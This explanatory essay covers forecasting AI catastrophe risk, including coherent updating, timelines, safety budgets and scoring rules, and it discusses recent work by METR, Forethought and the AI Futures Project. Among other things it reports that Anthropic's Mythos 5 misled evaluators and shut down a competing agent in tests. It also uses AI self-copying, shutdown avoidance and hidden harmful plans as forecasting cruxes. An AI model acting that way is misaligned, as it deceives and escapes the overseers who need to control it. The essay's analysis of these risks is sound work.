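Each run calculates the best amount for someone who already knows how large the risk is and how well the money works, so the 8.1% isn't a recommended budget. A government that doesn't know these things has to choose one budget based on how it would do across all the runs, just as the mayor has to judge each wall by how it would do in each storm. It should also spend some of the money early to find out whether the rest would help.

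The weakest part of Jones's calculation is how much the spending reduces risk, which Jones assumes because nobody has good data on it. A comment under the forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude, so a factor of more than 1,000) raises the same problem and adds a worse one, that the spending could increase the risk. People in the field often accuse each other of having made AI more dangerous while trying to make it safer, and the commenter fears that $100 billion a year could do the same on a larger scale. Jones's model allows for wasted spending but not for harmful spending. Including possible harm would favor starting with projects whose results people can check.

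Faster economic growth, like more spending on safety, might reduce the risk. Jones cites work by Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell suggesting that humanity is advanced enough to face high risks but not yet rich enough to spend sufficiently on reducing them. They suggest that faster growth could shorten this dangerous period.

### Acting without knowing when AI will arrive

Many of these choices also depend on *when* AI will transform the world, and people can plan for the average date too. In the July interview, Ord's median date for transformative AI was 2038. He defines this as AI that is capable of taking over the world and that at least doubles the speed of scientific progress. But his 80% range ran from about three years to more than a hundred. A plan designed for 2038 could be ten years too late, or depend on companies and governments that no longer matter by the time transformative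 AI arrives.

Ord (2026) argues in *Broad Timelines* that people should plan for this whole range. Governments should prepare for AI arriving soon, when the world is least ready, and also start projects that need many years, rather than pick whichever date is most convenient. Whether a project makes sense can depend on when AI arrives. Ord told Wiblin (2026) that starting a European alternative to American AI would be pointless if transformative AI is two years away, but could be the most important thing to do if it is ten years away.

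The chance that AI arrives first reduces the value of a slow project, but often by less than people expect. If there is a 20% chance that AI makes a five-year project useless before it is finished, the project keeps 80% of its expected value. With a 50% chance it keeps half, so a project that would otherwise do ten times as much good as a quick one is still five times better in expectation. Ord thinks people avoid such projects partly because they imagine how foolish they would feel if AI arrived a year too soon, but that regret wouldn't show that the choice was wrong.

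Someone who is 95% sure that AI will arrive within five years should discount slow projects much more heavily, because a slow project would have to be more than 20 times as good as a quick one to be the better choice. Ord gave his median in July 2026, so a reader who has since come to expect AI sooner should redo this calculation.

The main objection to Ord's advice is that preparing for AI to arrive early does more good. This work is more concrete, fewer people are doing it, and it helps in the period when society is least prepared. Ord accepts all of this but rejects the conclusion that everyone should do it. He wants the field to cover every plausible date while individuals specialize. Someone who can achieve something now should do so, and someone with a rare chance to build an institution over ten years should take it. This works only if people know what others are doing, since thousands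 of people deciding separately could easily all prepare for the same date.

It may also matter that work that prepares for AI coming early can still be useful if it comes late, while a slow project may be worthless if AI comes early. Forethought agrees that research on early AI builds a community that can later turn to other problems. But some slow projects will only be ready if they start now.

Forethought compares three dates for the full automation of AI research: the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. It uses the same split between the chance of avoiding catastrophe, here an AI takeover, and the value of what follows. It estimates that a future without a takeover would be worth 30% to 50% more if the date is 2035 than if it is 2027, mainly because a sudden transition makes extreme concentration of power more likely. Cutting the risk of takeover by 1 percentage point in the 2035 case would therefore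 do as much good as cutting it by 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 case.

Forethought concludes that work to prevent an AI takeover probably does the most good if AI research is automated within two to ten years. Researchers are best placed to help if this happens early in that range, and donors if it happens late. If automation takes more than ten years, work on improving the futures in which humanity survives probably does the most good, because humanity is then more likely to survive and benefit from it. Forethought calls these estimates rough, and they don't include how likely each date is. Someone choosing between two projects therefore still has to multiply the good each would do by the chance that automation happens in the period when that project would help.

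## Revising the forecast as evidence arrives

Suppose Omar gives the extremely bad outcome a 30% chance and is waiting for a major study of AI safety. He will raise his forecast to 80% if the study is worrying and lower it to 10% if it is reassuring. If he gives a worrying result probability *q*, his average forecast after the study is 80% × *q* + 10% × (1 − *q*). This equals his current 30% only when *q* is 2/7, so he must give a reassuring result a probability of 5/7.

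If he thought both results equally likely, his average forecast after the study would be 45%, so his forecast today should already be 45%. A coherent forecaster can't expect to become more worried or more hopeful on average. The arithmetic is the same as in Omar's two-stage tree, with the study's result as the first stage.

He can still predict the likely direction of the change. There is a 5 in 7 chance that the study will make him less worried, but that fall would be small, and the less likely rise would be large enough to balance it on average.

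A forecaster should also give at most a 1 in *x* chance that their probability will ever reach *x* times its current value. With a higher chance, the average of their possible future probabilities would exceed their current one. Lena, who gives the extremely bad outcome 1%, should think it at most 10% likely that she will ever raise that to 10%. The same limit applies to good outcomes. Yampolskiy's 99.99% for doom leaves 0.01% for survival, so he should think it at most 1% likely that he will ever raise his probability of survival to 1%.

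There is also a limit to how much a coherent forecast should swing back and forth on average. If we square each change in the forecast and add up the squares, the expected total is at most *p* × (1 − *p*), where *p* is the starting probability. For Omar's 30%, that is 0.21. A swing of 20 percentage points adds 0.04 to the total, so he should expect at most about five such swings before he learns the truth. If his forecast swings that far every week with his mood, the total will pass 0.21 in six weeks.

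### Carlsmith on predictable worry

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith noticed that many people became much more worried about AI after trying GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. That makes sense if they hadn't expected AI to improve so fast, but anyone who had expected it should have been worried already.

Carlsmith's example is a forecast about GPT-6, which was then years away. Someone is 80% sure that GPT-6 will be "scary smart". Once they see the model, they would put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 50% if it is scary smart and 10% if it isn't, so their forecast today should be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%. But a system nobody has seen isn't very frightening, so they may now estimate 20% and 10% for the two cases, which gives 18% overall. They would then jump to 50% when the frightening model arrives.

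This can cost them money. Suppose they agree to sell a ticket that pays $100 if there is a catastrophe, for $30, with the sale to go ahead only if GPT-6 is scary smart. At 20%, that looks like a $10 profit. When the model arrives, they think the ticket is worth $50, so by their own figures they are losing $20. (As before, we have to imagine that someone could collect.)

Carlsmith thinks he made this mistake himself. In 2021 he estimated a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2070 and a 65% chance of the advanced AI systems that could cause it. Together, these estimates implied a risk of only about 8% if such systems arrived, but he realized he would be much more frightened than an 8% risk warrants when facing a machine that outdid humans at science and strategy. He soon more than doubled his 5% estimate, a change he should have thought less than 50% likely.

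Some people should expect to become slightly more worried. In an example Carlsmith takes from Katja Grace, you are in a boat and think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is one, it has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill you, so your risk of dying is 8%. A mile ahead, a sign will tell you if there is no waterfall. You will probably see no sign, and your estimate of the risk should then rise to 10%. If it jumps to 50%, you have made a mistake. Someone who expects AI to become powerful but thinks it will probably be safe is in a similar position, as long as evidence about its safety comes late.

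### How far the argument goes

The argument shows that 18% today and a planned jump to 50% are inconsistent, but not which figure to change. People with a phobia of flying know that a crash will seem far more likely once they are on the plane, but they shouldn't raise their estimate beforehand. Carlsmith allows for this, but he usually trusts his later self because it will have seen more. That reason is weaker when the new model is exactly what the person predicted. His other reason is that seeing something up close can help people grasp what a word like "superintelligence" means. This is plausible, but it is a judgment about human psychology and doesn't follow from the rules of probability.

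The limits also assume that people have thought about what would change their minds. Carlsmith imagines someone who has to give a probability that the next president will be a potato. They say one in 10⁵⁰, and a moment later one in 10⁴⁰. A coherent forecaster would almost never revise a probability upward by a factor of ten billion, but this person is making up numbers. Carlsmith also warns against clinging to an old forecast in order to look consistent. If Lena comes to think that her 1% was careless, she should correct it immediately, however unlikely she once thought such a correction was.

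The argument works better against one-sided rules of evidence. In 2018, Carlsmith overheard a worried person say they would accept empirical arguments for concern but only theoretical ones for comfort. That rule is incoherent because if catching an AI in a serious deception would raise Omar's forecast of disaster, then a thorough search that finds none has to lower it, at least slightly.

### Evidence about power and evidence about direction

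Suppose powerful AI has a 50% chance of arriving. If it does, there is a 60% chance of a future worth 100 and a 40% chance of one worth 0. If it doesn't, the future is ordinary and worth 60. The table shows how different kinds of news would change this forecast.

| News | Chance of 100 | Chance of 0 | Chance of 60 | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 20% | 50% | 60 | 35 |
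| Powerful AI is 80% likely | 48% | 32% | 20% | 60 | 44 |
| The split improves to 70–30 | 35% | 15% | 50% | 65 | 33 |
| Powerful AI is 80% likely, and the split worsens to 50–50 | 40% | 40% | 20% | 52 | 45 |

News that AI will be powerful makes both extremes more likely. The average stays at 60 because an ordinary future is worth 60 and powerful AI is worth the same on average (0.6 × 100). If an ordinary future were worth 50, the same news would raise the average from 55 to 58. If it were worth 80, the average would fall from 70 to 64.

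News about alignment or governance shifts probability between very good and very bad outcomes without changing the probability of an ordinary future.

The value of improving the split between good and bad outcomes also depends on how likely powerful AI is. If it is 50% likely, a one-percentage-point improvement adds 0.5 to the average, and if it is 80% likely, the improvement adds 0.8. A breakthrough in AI capabilities that raises the probability from 50% to 80% can therefore make safety work 60% more valuable to someone without changing how hopeful they are overall.

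### The forecast of 2027

On November 10, 2026, the AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, moved its forecasts sharply earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They roughly define this as AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

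Their main evidence was a study by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. After examining Anthropic's internal data, METR estimated that the company was progressing about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speedup. Lifland and colleagues take this to mean that AI is multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their model's most aggressive forecast had put the chance of that much acceleration by November at less than 4%.

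The update was abrupt. In the spring, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for AI that can replace human programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* only slightly earlier dates and somewhat more confidence in them.

Zvi Mowshowitz makes the same complaint as Carlsmith about people who changed their minds this much. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, he argues that making a major update in response to METR's study is probably wise, but that it means the person had misjudged things earlier, because the AI companies were already describing this kind of speedup.

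A large jump in a forecast isn't a mistake in itself. If someone gives an event a 4% chance and would go to 60% after seeing it, that possibility adds only 0.04 × 60% = 2.4 percentage points to their earlier forecast. Whether this jump reflects a mistake depends on whether 4% was reasonable in August. Mowshowitz notes that METR's own team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration either, which suggests that it was hard to foresee. But he also notes that Anthropic had put the speedup at 1.5 or more about six weeks before METR's study came out. Forecasters who believed that figure should have moved their forecasts part of the way then.

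For Omar, this is mostly evidence about whether AI will become powerful. If it raises his probability of that from 80% to 90%, his chance of an extremely good future rises from 45% to 50%, his chance of an extremely bad one rises from 30% to 32.5%, and his chance of something in between falls from 25% to 17.5%. He might raise his 80% by less, because it is the chance that AI ever becomes powerful, and the forecast is about when.

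The date is still uncertain too. Chan and Huamani report METR's caution that the acceleration may be limited to well-specified tasks that a computer can grade, and that messier work may not have sped up as much (*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*). The AI Futures Project's methods give dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% (*Quickly, There's No Time*).

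Lifland and colleagues also say that companies are not on track to align such a system. This claim about the split needs separate evidence, because measuring how fast AI improves doesn't show how hard it is to control. Faster progress does affect the split if safety work takes a fixed number of years, since it leaves less time for that work. Someone who believes this should move toward the last row of the table, but has less reason to if they expect AI to speed up safety research just as much, as Bostrom's models partly assume.

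### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Evidence about the split is harder to find. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and very unlikely to have a severe, unnoticed misalignment affecting all their behavior. It rated the overall risk from misalignment "low". ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」*, a Japanese trade article, reported that the company had rated the risk "very low" in February, and that in tests since then its Mythos 5 model had misled evaluators and shut down a competing AI agent.

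METR published its assessment in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and they weren't confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

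The "low" rating should hardly change Omar's estimate of how likely alignment is to be easy. If today's models are too weak to cause a catastrophe, the risk from them is low whether alignment is easy or hard. Suppose he thinks such a rating is 90% likely if alignment is easy and 80% likely if it is hard, and he starts with a 60% chance that it is easy. His odds rise from 1.5 to 1.5 × 0.9 / 0.8, or about 1.7, so his new probability is 63%. If METR had instead verified that training gave the models safe aims, and he thought that result three times as likely if alignment is easy than if it is hard, he would move to 82%. The doubts about Anthropic's methods are a reason to lower his estimate, so after the actual "low" rating he might reasonably stay at 60%.

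The argument that models are safe because they are weak also stops applying as they improve. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought these models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Since Anthropic's progress has accelerated, low risk in July 2026 is weak evidence that the risk will be low in 2027.

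### Skeptics and concerned experts

The Forecasting Research Institute has tested whether people who disagree about AI risk can find evidence that would bring their views closer. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the study, which recruited 11 skeptics and 11 people concerned about AI. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters, people with a record of very accurate forecasts. For eight weeks in April and May 2023, the participants read background material, argued online and held video calls in pairs, where each had to summarize the other's view. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

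At the start of the debate, the median skeptic gave a 0.10% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 25%. By the end, the medians were 0.12% and 20%. The debate caused little of this small convergence. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, three of them because policymakers and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously. Each side could state the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap.

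The participants also looked for *cruxes*, events observable by 2030 that would change their forecasts of catastrophe. They and the researchers proposed about 250 and made forecasts on the most promising. The table shows group medians for some of them. Each pair of figures gives the chance of catastrophe if the event happens and if it doesn't.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance of event | Concerned: if yes / if no | Skeptics: chance of event | Skeptics: if yes / if no |
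|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testers find that AI can copy itself and avoid shutdown | 25% | 25% / 23% | 1% | 1% / 0.1% |
| Respected alignment researchers change their views | 20% | 6% / 32% | 3% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| Superforecasters change their views | 30% | 28% / 17% | 5% | 1% / 0.02% |
| Major powers go to war | 12% | 40% / 19% | 2% | 0.2% / 0.12% |
| AI solves novel mathematical problems | 10% | 20% / 24% | 20% | 0.12% / 0.10% |
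| US growth averages over 4% a year | 25% | 25% / 25% | 10% | 0.1% / 0.1% |

The finding about copying and shutdown was one of the best cruxes for bringing the two sides together. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would, on average, shrink the gap between the median pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. For at least half of each group, the most informative question was 5% to 10% as useful as knowing whether the catastrophe will happen.

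Economic growth and most AI capabilities, including the ability to solve new mathematical problems, turned out to be weak cruxes. Going by both groups' answers in 2023, even the proof of the Riemann hypothesis by Claude and Levent Alpöge in November 2026 should hardly have changed either group's forecast. This is probably because both groups already gave about a 90% chance to AI surpassing humans at most economically valuable mental work by 2100. Since they agreed about the first stage of Omar's tree, they had little to learn from more news about how powerful AI was becoming. Their disagreements were about how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone and how well society would respond.

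The limit on large rises also made convergence unlikely. A skeptic at 0.1% should see at most a 0.5% chance of ever reaching the concerned group's 20%, so no event they consider reasonably likely could raise their forecast that far.

The groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The concerned group's median forecast was a 40% chance that AI would cause extinction, a huge fall in population or very low well-being, and the skeptics' was 30%. The concerned group expected most of that danger before 2100, while the skeptics spread it over the whole period.

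The study had only 22 participants, chosen because they disagreed, so it can't show how experts in general would respond to evidence. Capabilities matter more to the institute's larger monthly panel, whose median forecast of catastrophe depends heavily on how capable AI is in 2030. But the panel counts much smaller disasters as catastrophes, so its forecasts don't show that either side in the 2023 study would now answer differently.

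### Scoring forecasts before the end

Forecasters need a score that rewards honesty. A scoring rule is *proper* if people expect their best score when they report the probability they believe. The Brier penalty is proper because honest reports minimize the expected penalty. If Omar believes an event has a chance *p* and reports *q*, his expected penalty is *p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*², which equals *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)². His report affects only the last term, which is zero only when he reports *p*.

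Rules that seem reasonable can fail this test. Suppose the penalty is the distance between the forecast and the result, without squaring. If Omar believes 30% and says so, he expects a penalty of 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42. If he says 0%, he expects only 0.3.

Even the Brier penalty stops being proper for extinction forecasts, because nobody will be around to apply it if extinction happens. Omar is penalized only if humanity survives, so his expected penalty for reporting a probability of *q* is 0.7 × *q*², which is lowest when he reports 0%. Ranking forecasters by how well their extinction forecasts have scored so far would therefore put those who gave the lowest probabilities at the top, whatever the true risk was.

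The Brier penalty also barely separates small probabilities. If no catastrophe happens, someone who said 0.1% gets a penalty of 0.000001 and someone who said 1% gets 0.0001, although the second person thought the danger ten times as likely. A logarithmic penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, is also proper and separates them somewhat better, at 0.001 and 0.01. Rosenberg and colleagues used logarithms to measure their cruxes because they thought a change from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%. But a forecaster who gives 0% to even one event that then happens gets an infinite penalty.

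Nobody can score Omar's forecasts of the extreme outcomes, so he has to link them to something he can observe sooner. Suppose he thinks there is a 40% chance alignment is hard. He also thinks the chance that outside testers will catch a widely used AI system hiding a serious harmful plan by the end of 2028 is 60% if alignment is hard and 30% if it is easy. His overall probability is then 0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 30% = 42%, which others can score in 2029. He has also committed himself to raising his probability that alignment is hard to 57% if testers catch such a system, and lowering it to 28% if they don't.

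One such question shows very little about a forecaster, just as the AI Futures Project's surprise in November doesn't prove that its model was bad. A record becomes informative only over many questions. Forecasts about AI also tend to go wrong together, because one unexpectedly fast year can make dozens of them wrong. Fifty answers may therefore amount to only a few independent tests.

A good record on short-term questions may not settle the argument about the extremes. In a 2022 tournament by the same institute, AI experts and superforecasters often agreed about what AI would do in the next few years but disagreed widely about extinction. Two people who make the same short-term forecasts get the same score, whichever of them is right about 2100. Their views can be tested against each other only on questions where they imply different answers. After eight weeks of looking, the 2023 participants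 had found few such questions that mattered much to both sides.
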